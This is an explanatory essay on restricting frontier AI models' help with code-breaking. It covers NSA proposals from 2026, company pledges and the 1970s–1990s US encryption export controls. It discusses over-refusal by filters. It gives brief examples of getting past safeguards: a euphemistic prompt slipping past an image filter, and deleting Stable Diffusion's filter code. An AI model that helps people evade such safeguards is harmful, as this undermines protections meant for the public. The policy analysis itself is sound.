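# Restricting mathematical, cyber and biological help from frontier AI models: the proposals and why they are hard to specify

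## What it means to restrict a capability

A capability restriction is any measure meant to stop an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or some of its users, from doing one kind of task while leaving the rest available. Governments and AI companies turn to these measures where a model's help could do great harm: in making biological weapons, in attacking computers and, since late 2026, in the mathematics that protects the internet. Such restrictions are hard to specify because harmful and useful help often consist of the same words.

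Suppose two people send the same request to an AI model. Each pastes in the public description of a digital signature scheme, the kind of algorithm a browser uses to check that a website is genuine, and asks for a faster way to work out the secret key. One helped design the scheme and wants to know whether it is safe, and the other wants to forge signatures, but if the model finds a method, both will get the same answer.

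The designer's half of this story has a real counterpart. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers at the company set its model Claude Mythos Preview to work on HAWK, a signature scheme under review at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that sets encryption standards. In about 60 hours, using roughly $100,000 worth of computing, the model found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that two years of expert review had missed. The expected amount of computation needed to recover a key of the smallest size fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain out of practical reach, and nobody had yet deployed HAWK, so the result harmed no one. If a bank had been signing payments with those short keys, a forger could have used the same work to attack it.

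A capability is dual use if it can serve both harmful and beneficial ends. The tests that measure such capabilities can also be dual use. For example, Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, drew attention to CryptanalysisBench, a set of test problems intended both for tracking AI's progress at code-breaking and for stress-testing new cryptographic schemes before anyone relies on them.

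### Encryption as a lock

Encryption turns a message into a form that only the holder of a key can read. Much of it works like the example in NIST's *What Is Post-Quantum Cryptography?*. A computer can multiply two very large prime numbers almost at once, but a conventional computer given only the product might need billions of years to find the primes. Plus Magazine, a mathematics magazine, compares the multiplication to snapping a padlock shut, with the primes as the key that opens it. The encryption is secure only as long as nobody finds a quick way to solve the underlying mathematical problem. Post-quantum cryptography replaces factoring with other problems that experts believe will be too hard for both quantum and conventional computers.

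Cryptographers can only believe that no shortcut exists, because nobody has proved it. They rely instead on a record of failed attacks. NIST published 69 candidate schemes for its post-quantum standards and invited the world's experts to break them. Seven years of scrutiny exposed weaknesses in some candidates. According to NIST's *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk*, this process builds confidence in the remaining schemes. Cryptanalysis, the study of how to break encryption and signatures, is thus also the only way to find out whether they are safe. The confidence remains provisional. On December 3, after assessing Anthropic's published results, NIST (2026) stood by its post-quantum standards and, in the same statement, urged cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections.

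A restriction on cryptanalysis can influence who finds a flaw in a cryptographic scheme and when, but the flaw remains until someone replaces the scheme. In a joint statement of December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet, and noted that these weaknesses "have always existed".

### Ability, behaviour, access and research conduct

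The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their generality makes a single capability hard to restrict, because a company can't simply decline to build a code-breaking model if the ability to break codes comes with the model's other abilities. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, a field with applications in cryptography. OpenAI described the model as general-purpose, with no specialisation in mathematics, a point that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, stressed in *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities*. The National Security Agency (NSA), which does the US government's own code-breaking, also linked mathematics to cryptography. It said in a joint statement with two other federal offices on December 2 that skill at unsolved mathematics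 has "real implications" for cryptographic systems.

Proposals to restrict such models often conflate several things that need separate treatment, the first of which is what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because an early test can miss a capability that more prompting would reveal. When Anthropic's researchers first pointed Mythos at AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, the model would not work on the problem and replied that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher then wrote one line saying that models assume such problems are impossible and need a good deal of prompting. After about a week of work and a few more short prompts, the model had an attack on a weakened version of AES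 (7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10) that ran 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one.

Developers can try to limit what a model is able to do, chiefly through training. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023), an early paper on capability restrictions, gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data so that the model would be bad at producing them. It is much less clear what data a developer could filter out to make a model bad at cryptanalysis but still good at algebra.

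Refusals and classifiers can limit the help a user gets from a model, but they leave the model's underlying ability intact. A refusal is a trained response in which the model declines a request. A classifier is a separate model that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks those in a forbidden category. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, a user could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

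A restriction can also depend on who is asking. Under trusted access, a company gives vetted users help that it withholds from the public. Anthropic did this with Mythos, which Gizmodo reported it would release only to select organisations and governments because of its skill at cracking software. Someone designing a signature scheme might then get an answer that a forger would not, even if both asked the same model the same question. These restrictions depend on the model staying on the company's own computers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and then run or alter them, so the developer no longer decides who can ask, and users can remove any refusals the developer trained into it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes such models as having "no undo button".

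None of these controls would have affected the discoveries that caused the alarm of December 2026. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI made them while testing unreleased models, when there was no public product to refuse requests and there were no customers to vet. A fourth object of control is therefore what a company's own researchers may do with unreleased models. The NSA asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to a New York Times story relayed by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Such a pause could limit research without changing any customer's access, and making the public chatbot refuse questions about ciphers would not enforce it.

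### Who can impose a restriction, and how firmly

The loosest form of restriction is company policy. Many developers publish a safety framework that commits them to certain precautions when a model reaches a stated level of ability, but they can change these commitments. A contract goes further because it also binds the customer, but the usual penalty for breaching the terms of service is loss of access, which does not matter to someone who has already obtained the help they wanted.

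An informal government request can stop work even though it has no legal force. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, cited unnamed sources who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The report left open whether the stricter rules the agency was considering would be formal requirements. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, was less sure that every company had complied, and likened the agency's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime".

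The executive order of June 2026 falls between a request and a rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the order lets developers show certain models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. But according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, participation might be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national-security scrutiny and a damaged reputation.

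Export controls and statutes are law, and companies that violate them face penalties. Export controls govern which technology may leave the country and who may receive it. The Commerce Department has historically run them for cryptography, and in October 2022 the US government imposed them on AI chips bound for China. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, provides for civil penalties enforced by the state's attorney general, as Morrison Foerster (2025) noted. The California Assembly's analysts called it a "very light-touch approach" built on transparency. It requires developers to disclose information but does not put any subject off limits. A request with no penalties attached has reportedly had more effect on the research, halting it at three of the leading companies.

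### Four questions, and three ways to get them wrong

Whoever imposes the restriction has to write down what it restricts. Any such specification must answer four questions:

- Which subject? It might be number theory, all of cryptography, or a list of named ciphers.
- Which act? Explaining a known attack, discovering a new one, turning it into working code and publishing it are all different acts.
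- What level of ability? A rule might apply to every model, or only above a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which extra safeguards become compulsory.
- Which user? The public, vetted specialists and the company's own staff could each face a different rule.

The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI raises these questions. The companies promised more safeguards, on both commercial and internal models, to keep them from helping to develop "new attacks on widely used cryptography". The wording is fairly careful. It would allow the HAWK work, since nobody used HAWK, and it would allow help with attacks already in textbooks. But it is unclear whether it covers the attack on 7-round AES. AES is widely used, but the 7-round version appears only in research papers that aim to learn something about the full cipher. The promise also specifies no level of ability and makes no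 visible exception for people whose job is to test ciphers.

A specification that covers too much leads to over-refusal, where legitimate requests are blocked or declined. Anderljung and Hazell report that DALL-E 2 would not generate a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. A specification can also cover too little, as when a user gets a violent image past a filter by asking for a horse lying "in a puddle of red liquid", another of their examples. A single filter can make both mistakes, and reducing one usually increases the other.

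Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose a way to score it. Their score multiplies a value ratio by a targetedness ratio:

value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (harm per misuse ÷ value per use)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses the rule catches ÷ share of legitimate uses it catches) × (its effect on a caught misuse ÷ its effect on a caught use)

The score is the harm a rule prevents divided by the value it destroys, so a rule is worth having only if its score is above 1. For illustration, if 100 requests in a million are malicious, and each does a thousand times as much harm as a legitimate request does good, the value ratio is about 0.1. A filter that completely stops 90% of the malicious requests and 1% of the legitimate ones has a targetedness ratio of 90, so its score is about 90 × 0.1 = 9. The filter is therefore worth having, even though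 it blocks about 10,000 legitimate requests to stop 90 malicious ones.

The designer and the forger sent the same words, so a filter that checks only the words must stop both at the same rate. The targetedness ratio drops to 1, the score falls to 0.1, and no improvement in the filter will raise it. Raising the score would require evidence that the harm is far greater than supposed, or information about the person asking.

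A rule may also be impossible to check, which is easier to overlook because the rule can look fine on paper. "No help for people who intend to forge signatures" draws the line where most people would want it, but no one can see intent in a request. A rule based on the answer instead of the asker is also hard to check. The NSA is reportedly considering a right to a first look at any significant finding in AI code-breaking, but somebody must first establish that there is a finding. Mythos came up with its AES attack in a week, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that it was correct, whereas a classifier has to decide while the user waits.

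Secrecy can also make thresholds hard to check. The June executive order has officials measure models' cyber abilities through a classified benchmarking process, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the threshold is sensible or whether a given model has crossed it. There is a real argument for the secrecy. Anderljung and Hazell point out that speed cameras work less well once drivers know where they are, and that a precise public rule lets people do anything just short of breaking it. But the secrecy also keeps an honest cryptographer from knowing, before asking, whether a question is allowed.

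## The NSA's proposed limits on AI code-breaking, and the controls that came before

The NSA's request for a pause and its draft rules followed talks that stayed private for months. VandeHei traces the talks to the summer of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were advancing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. One fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the work and build on it. That helps to explain why the NSA asked for a halt to the research itself, since a spy could copy even an unpublished method from a company's computers.

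### From a private pause to a public warning

The fullest account of the pauses is Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report that relies on two unnamed sources. One source said Anthropic paused in October. Both said Google nearly stopped its cryptography research in November.

OpenAI's pause is harder to date. On November 30, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, had recently told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. According to *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (Faisal, 2026), Chen also wanted any such work kept "need-to-know" and thought a breakthrough could do more damage than the flaws that force emergency repairs across many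 websites. The New York Times did not report the NSA's request until three days after The Information's article, so the pause at first looked like OpenAI's own precaution.

According to Faisal, neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request as of December 4. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to confirming it on a podcast that aired on December 6. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how it proceeds and "who sees what when".

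Outsiders had suspected something for weeks. In October, OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* described the concern this caused among leading cryptographers. The timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) begins on November 25, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the companies were almost certainly holding back discoveries about encryption. On November 30, Anthropic published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards. The government's alarm was about separate, unpublished findings, not these papers.

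The government went public on December 2, when the NSA (2026) told the operators of national security systems, the government's most sensitive networks, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Its new reason for urgency was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect encryption now in use. It also repeated an older reason, that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read once they could. This stockpiling limits what a pause can achieve. If a foreign agency recorded a message in 2026, replacing the encryption in 2027 does not protect that message. It stays private only while the weakness in the old scheme stays hidden or too difficult to exploit.

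In a statement with two other federal offices on the same day, the NSA also said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the NSA told operators in its guidance to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that secure ordinary websites. That night Apple, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Cloudflare, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly urged everyone to adopt post-quantum encryption as soon as possible. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, collected the reactions. The bluntest came from Matthew Prince, head of Cloudflare, which helps run and protect websites. He had been briefed and could not give details, but he advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of public-key encryption in use before the post-quantum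 standards. On December 3, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve.

Officials had thus withheld the method but revealed much about the subject. They could hardly avoid this, because users need to know which system is faulty before they can replace it, but the same advice tells attackers where to look.

Anthropic and OpenAI published their joint statement on December 5. They said they had consulted closely with the government about what to disclose and when, and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They also defended the kind of research they had reportedly stopped, explaining that they test models' cryptographic abilities before release partly because finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first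 half of 2027. The general goal of American and British authorities is the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). If someone rediscovered the weaknesses in 2028, the two companies might be protected while many other organisations were still exposed.

The Reuters report on the proposed rules followed on December 6. By the next day, the proposals faced open opposition. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reported that major companies and independent experts thought research controls would hurt national security.

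### Two wordings of the same ban

OpenAI's instruction to its staff and the pledge in the joint statement both rule out code-breaking, but they differ in scope. The Information paraphrased the instruction as covering "problems that might break cryptography", though Chen's own wording may have been narrower. Faisal's retelling, "could undermine cryptography", is broader still, since a result can undermine confidence in a cipher without breaking it. The pledge, in the companies' own words, covers "new attacks on widely used cryptography".

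Read literally, the two wordings treat some common tasks as follows.

| Task | "Problems that might break cryptography" | "New attacks on widely used cryptography" |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for a faster way to factor large numbers | Covered, because success would break RSA | Unclear if the user asks only about numbers and never mentions encryption |
| Testing a proposed scheme that nobody uses yet, such as HAWK | Covered | Not covered |
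| Attacking a shortened version of a widely used cipher | Probably covered | Unclear |
| Explaining a published attack | Not covered, because someone has already solved the problem | Not covered, because the attack is not new |
| Turning a published attack into working code | Probably not covered | Probably not covered, unless the code adds something new |
| Working on an open problem with no known link to encryption | Unclear, because a link might appear later | Not covered unless the work produces an attack |

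The word "might" makes the instruction broad. A researcher has to apply it before starting work, when nobody knows where the mathematics will lead, and a cautious researcher will drop anything that could conceivably matter. The pledge is narrower because it depends on what the work produces. That also makes it harder to apply in time, because a safeguard may detect a new attack only once the model has found most of it.

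Neither wording clearly prohibits a model from turning a published attack into a working program, although a criminal may need no other help. Both focus on discovery, which makes sense if the main fear is that a model will find an unknown weakness. OpenAI's instruction also applies to people, who can ask a manager about a doubtful case. The pledge also covers commercial models, where a classifier has to decide such cases.

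### Clearances for sensitive work

The rules reported by Reuters go beyond either wording. The NSA has shared them with the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would be formal requirements, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Everything known about their content comes from the same two anonymous sources. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the report for a technology news site that had not independently verified it.

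One proposal would require people in the AI industry to hold a US government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work. It would limit who may do the research without banning the research itself. No definition of "sensitive" has been published. The term could mean attacking a cipher that banks rely on, or it could include designing a new one, since designers spend much of their time trying to break their own work. It is also unclear who counts as part of "the AI industry". A university professor who rents a commercial model to study ciphers may not, but exempting academics like her would miss a good deal of research, while covering them would extend the rule to much of academic cryptography.

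Clearances are also poorly suited to mathematics. A clearance normally gives someone access to secrets the government already has. Geo News noted that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classified information lets officials classify only what the government owns, produces or controls, and bars them from classifying basic research not clearly related to national security. The best-known exception is nuclear weapons design, which the Atomic Energy Act makes secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. To demand clearances for privately funded mathematics, the government would probably need a similar statute, or contracts that brought the companies' research under its control. Reuters could not find out how the NSA meant to enforce the requirement. The requirement would also shut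 out many of the companies' foreign researchers unless they obtained exemptions.

### A first look for the NSA

Another proposal would give the NSA the right to a first look at any significant finding in AI-backed code-breaking. It would restrict disclosure but let companies keep searching. "Significant" is again undefined. A method that makes an attack a thousand times faster may be a major advance to specialists even if the attack would still take billions of years. Reuters did not say how soon companies would have to report a finding or what would happen after the NSA saw it. If the NSA could then delay publication, the rule would amount to censorship in advance. If it could only see findings first, the rule would add little to what Anthropic and OpenAI did voluntarily when they reported their discoveries to the government.

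Cryptographers have a particular reason to care what the NSA does with a finding, because the agency both protects American systems and eavesdrops on foreign ones. A flaw in a common cipher is useful to its eavesdroppers only until someone fixes it. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, gives the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers from which computers make keys. The method depended on two published constants. Anyone who had chosen them in a certain way could use a small sample of the output to predict the rest, and therefore the keys. Two Microsoft researchers pointed this out in 2007. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, exposed the agency's efforts to weaken cryptography, including its influence on this standard. NIST later withdrew the method.

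The December 2 warning, however, is evidence that the NSA did not want only to exploit the weaknesses. After learning of serious weaknesses in private, it urged everyone to stop relying on the affected systems, sooner than even the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. Outsiders can't tell whether it exploited the weaknesses before then. The government already has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to reveal flaws it knows about. Several agencies weigh the benefit of spying against the benefit of repair. A first-look rule would be easier to trust if it sent findings through that process by a fixed deadline, but neither source mentioned such a provision.

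### Limits on commercial users

The remaining proposal would limit commercial AI users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. It is the closest to existing practice. When Reuters asked OpenAI about the NSA's plans, the company pointed to the joint statement and its promise of safeguards on commercial models. The proposal is also the easiest to impose, because the companies already control what their customers can ask.

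As reported, the proposal is broader than the companies' pledge because it contains neither "new" nor "widely used". Read literally, it would stop a student from rediscovering a textbook attack and the designers of an experimental scheme from testing it before anyone adopts it. The sources may have left those qualifications out. "Commercial users" is just as vague, and could include a bank's security team or a university with a paid account. But the word "algorithms" may make the rule narrower than it sounds. The software that runs a mathematically sound cipher can still contain a mistake, and looking for that mistake is different from looking for a weakness in the algorithm.

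Castro objects that a limit on finding vulnerabilities would leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. The strength of this objection depends on who would lose access. Most of the useful searching might continue if vetted testers kept access, but if every customer lost it, the search would be left to the companies' own researchers, who have reportedly stopped looking.

### Voluntary review of research papers

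A clearance requirement would be the most stringent American restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, according to Reuters. The controls of that period were meant to keep foreigners from obtaining strong encryption, whereas the 2026 proposals are meant to limit the spread of knowledge about its weaknesses. But officials then faced the same drafting problem of describing a branch of mathematics in words that a researcher could follow.

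In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) that its conferences might be breaking arms-export law by spreading cryptography research to foreigners. The NSA denied any part in the letter. The law had not changed and nobody was charged, but researchers took the warning seriously. At an IEEE symposium that October, Martin Hellman of Stanford, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, presented two students' work in their place because the university's lawyers thought a professor was safer from prosecution. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the inventors of RSA held back copies of their paper for months while lawyers considered the risk.

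In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House that using the export rules to stop private researchers from publishing on cryptography was unconstitutional, but the rules stayed in place. That spring the government used a different law, the Invention Secrecy Act, against George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. The order barred Davida from discussing the invention, under threat of prison. Officials lifted it within about two months, after his university protested.

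The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought a settlement with the universities. The American Council on Education convened a Public Cryptography Study Group, which in 1981 recommended a voluntary system in which researchers would send their manuscripts to the NSA. The agency could ask them to change or withhold a paper, but they could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented and argued that the case for any restraint was weak.

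This voluntary rule gave the NSA a first look at papers. It could work even with a vague definition of what was sensitive, because an author who misjudged broke no law. But it could not hold a paper back for long if anyone else had a copy. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper on two ciphers designed by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, a large government contractor, complied. One of the paper's reviewers passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

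### Encryption as a munition

The law Meyer had cited controlled arms exports. The State Department's Munitions List placed encryption alongside tanks and missiles, so anyone exporting it needed a licence. Giving technical data to a foreigner counted as an export even inside the United States. The rule was reasonably clear for shipping a cipher machine but much less clear for sharing an idea.

In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* needed an export licence. The department said it did not. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing source code printed in the book, and the department classed the disk as a munition, even though a foreigner could buy the book and type in the code.

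Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, tested the boundary more thoroughly. His program Snuffle turned a hash function into a cipher. A hash function condenses a message into a short fingerprint, and exporters did not need a munitions licence for one, but adding a few lines of code to it produced a controlled item. In 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, and it answered that the program was a munition. The next year he resubmitted the material as five separate items, including an academic paper and a set of instructions in plain English. The department told him that all five needed a licence. After he sued in 1995, it said that the paper did not need one, which he could not have learned from the regulations.

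Bernstein won in the district court. In May 1999 a panel of the federal Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed, two to one. The majority held that source code of this kind is expression, and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. They objected mainly to the almost unlimited discretion the scheme gave officials. The court later withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government rewrote its rules before that panel could decide. The opinion therefore binds no court. The Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code in a similar case in 2000, *Junger v. Daley*, but left room for the government to justify restricting it.

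The reasoning in these cases would apply most directly to a first-look rule that let the NSA delay publication. It would matter less if a company decided on its own to make its chatbot refuse, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private firms. A refusal the government had privately demanded would fall somewhere between the two, and a customer might never learn enough about the demand to challenge it.

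### The 40-bit key

The government found a test for mass-market software that anyone could apply. Under a 1992 deal with the software industry, the State Department gave fast approval to products that used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with keys of no more than 40 bits.

The number of possible keys doubles with every added bit. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys abroad, so the domestic version had 2^88 times as many possible keys. An attacker who can try 2^40 keys could read a foreign customer's traffic but would have almost no chance of reading an American customer's the same way.

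Such attackers soon appeared. In August 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez recovered the key to a Netscape session in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1996 Schneier and six other specialists, among them Matt Blaze, Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, published a report on minimal key lengths for commercial security. They calculated that a $400 chip could find a 40-bit key in about five hours, and recommended at least 75 bits for immediate use and 90 for information that had to stay secret for 20 years.

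A fixed limit on key length gives less protection as computing gets cheaper. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, an attacker with the same budget can break a key one bit longer every 18 months. Over the eight years from 1992 to 2000, that adds more than five bits and makes the same key about 40 times cheaper to break. Officials raised the limit late, allowing general exports of 56-bit encryption only in 1998. That summer, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine it had built for under $250,000.

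In 1993 the Clinton administration also tried to allow stronger encryption on condition that the government could decrypt it. It proposed the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt calls while government agencies held copies of the keys. Each chip transmitted a block of data that let officials identify the right key, protected by a 16-bit checksum. Blaze showed in 1994 that a user could try random blocks until one passed the check, leaving officials with a block that didn't identify the key. With only 65,536 possible checksums, the search took less than an hour on average. The administration eventually abandoned the plan, which, as Castro notes, also faced strong opposition from technology companies and security researchers. An outsider's cryptanalysis exposed the flaw, so the episode counts against any rule that would have kept people like Blaze from studying the system.

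The Commerce Department, which had taken over most of the controls in 1996, dropped the key-length limit for most purposes on January 14, 2000. Companies could export encryption of any strength to most private customers after a single technical review, and products sold at retail could also go to foreign governments. Programmers could post freely available source code online if they notified the government. Exports to embargoed countries remained prohibited.

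The weak ciphers stayed in use after the rule ended. Software makers had built 40-bit ciphers into their products so that domestic and foreign versions could connect to each other, and many operators never removed them. In 2016 Nimrod Aviram and colleagues published DROWN, an attack on servers that still accepted the old export ciphers. An attacker could probe such a server, and its responses would reveal information about its newer connections, even when those used strong encryption. The researchers decrypted one of these connections in under eight hours with $440 worth of rented computing. They estimated that a third of all servers offering encrypted web pages were vulnerable, 16 years after the government had dropped the limit.

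The 40-bit limit and the munitions rules both failed, but the limit was clearer. Netscape's engineers knew exactly what they could ship, and critics could calculate how much it weakened security. The munitions rules gave Hellman's students and Bernstein no such number, so they had to rely on lawyers, on a professor's willingness to take the risk for them, or on years of litigation. Rules this vague restrain careful people first, and the effect is hard to measure because nobody counts the papers that researchers decide not to write.

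The proposals of 2026, as reported, resemble the munitions rules more than the key-length limit. The government could set a more precise rule by publishing a list of ciphers and forbidding models to help anyone reduce the work of breaking one of them below a stated number of steps, say 2^80. Developers would know which schemes they could test freely. But officials would have to revise the list as organisations adopted new schemes, and the number as computers improved. They would also need a way to verify a claimed attack before it spread.

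Existing export law also offers a definition, which covers products designed to defeat encryption in order to obtain keys, passwords or readable text. This definition works for a purpose-built code-breaking machine, but it would miss the frontier models that caused the alarm, because nobody designed them specifically for code-breaking.

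## Where mathematics ends and code-breaking begins

Nobody builds frontier models specifically for code-breaking, so a restriction on them has to describe the forbidden work itself. It could define that work by its subject, its target, its output, its likely consequence or the purpose of the person asking. Past discoveries can be used to test all five definitions. A definition wrongly covers a case if it would have stopped work that put nobody at risk, and misses a case if it would have allowed work that led to a code being broken.

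### By subject

The simplest rule would restrict help with a named branch of mathematics. Lattices would be an obvious choice, because several post-quantum cryptography standards depend on them. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the ones used in these schemes usually have hundreds of dimensions. Long, nearly parallel arrows can describe the same grid as short arrows that are close to perpendicular. Lattice-based schemes are secure only as long as an attacker who knows the long arrows cannot find very short ones.

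In 1982 Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published a method, now known as LLL, that quickly finds fairly short arrows. They used it to factor polynomials, whose factors correspond to short arrows in a suitable lattice. By 1983 Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, had used LLL against knapsack ciphers, and so had Jeffrey Lagarias and Andrew Odlyzko. In a knapsack cipher, which Merkle and Hellman had introduced in 1978, the message determines which numbers from a public list the sender adds up, and an eavesdropper sees only the total. The selection the eavesdropper needs to recover also corresponds to a short arrow.

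A ban on lattice research would have stopped the development of LLL. It would also have covered the work of Odlyzko and Herman te Riele, who in 1985 used LLL to disprove the Mertens conjecture, a 19th-century claim in number theory with no bearing on security.

The same ban would not have covered a discovery about 3-SAT, a problem that involves no lattices or prime numbers. The task is to decide whether true-or-false variables can be given values that satisfy every condition on a long list, where each condition involves three variables. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. By the end of November, researchers had used the refutation to devise new attacks on structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes the post-quantum standards efficient. The Cryptography Incident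 Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside cryptographers, mentions these attacks in a footnote to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

Adding neighbouring subjects to the ban would make it very broad. *0/1 integer programming over polytopes of Chvátal rank one* (2026) proves that certain problems in optimisation, the field used to plan crew schedules and delivery routes, are as hard as lattice problems used in encryption. A fast general method for solving those optimisation problems would therefore also be an attack on that encryption.

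### By target

A rule against attacking only a listed set of ciphers in use would leave most mathematics alone. AES would be near the top of any such list, yet the best known attack on the full cipher is harmless. It beats trying every key by only about two bits, according to Nasr and Carlini in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, so an attacker would still need roughly 2^126 attempts. A rule against attacking AES would have covered this research with no benefit.

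The rule could avoid that mistake by ignoring attacks that need more than, say, 2^80 steps. But it would also exempt the attack that Mythos found on 7-round AES. Nasr and Carlini estimate that this attack takes between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 encryptions, down from 2^99. To use it, an attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing.

A numerical limit does not help with work that has no target. In 1997 Ernst Kani published a paper about counting curves that included a theorem on how pairs of elliptic curves combine into more complicated surfaces. SIKE, a scheme whose basic design dates from 2011, relied on a secret route between two elliptic curves. It also published extra information so that both sides could agree on a key. In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used Kani's theorem to show that this extra information reveals the route, and their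 program recovered a key in about an hour. NIST had advanced SIKE to a fourth round of review earlier that month, and Google and Cloudflare had tested it on live web connections in 2019.

A list of targets might have included SIKE in 2022, but not in 1997, when Kani published his theorem and SIKE did not yet exist. Blocking Kani's work would also have deprived defenders of a tool, since designers have used the theorem to build signature schemes, including recent versions of SQIsign, another NIST candidate.

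### By output

One advantage of a rule against producing working attacks is that a computer can check whether an attack works, so nobody has to judge whether the mathematics looks dangerous. In *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), a program holds the secret key and answers only the queries that an attacker is allowed to make. The model submits its attack as code, and the program runs the code again with fresh random values to see whether it succeeds.

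Testing whether an attack works does not show whether anyone uses the scheme. Two models independently found a way to recover the full key of SpoC, a cipher that NIST considered for small devices but did not choose. A rule against working attacks would have covered this finding, even though it endangered nobody.

The rule would also take effect late. When models failed to break one of the benchmark's weaker schemes, they had typically found the right weakness but run out of budget while turning it into code, and a competent person could finish the code.

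Something similar happened with HAWK. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved in *HAWK* that anyone who knew a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could halve the scheme's strength in bits. They left open whether anyone could find such a symmetry, so their paper contained no working attack and this rule would not have covered it. Mythos found one the following year, supervised by a researcher who was not an expert on lattices. The resulting attack uses their theorem in its last step. In *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, Green (2026) found it particularly concerning that the attack needed only well-known tools and no fundamentally new mathematics.

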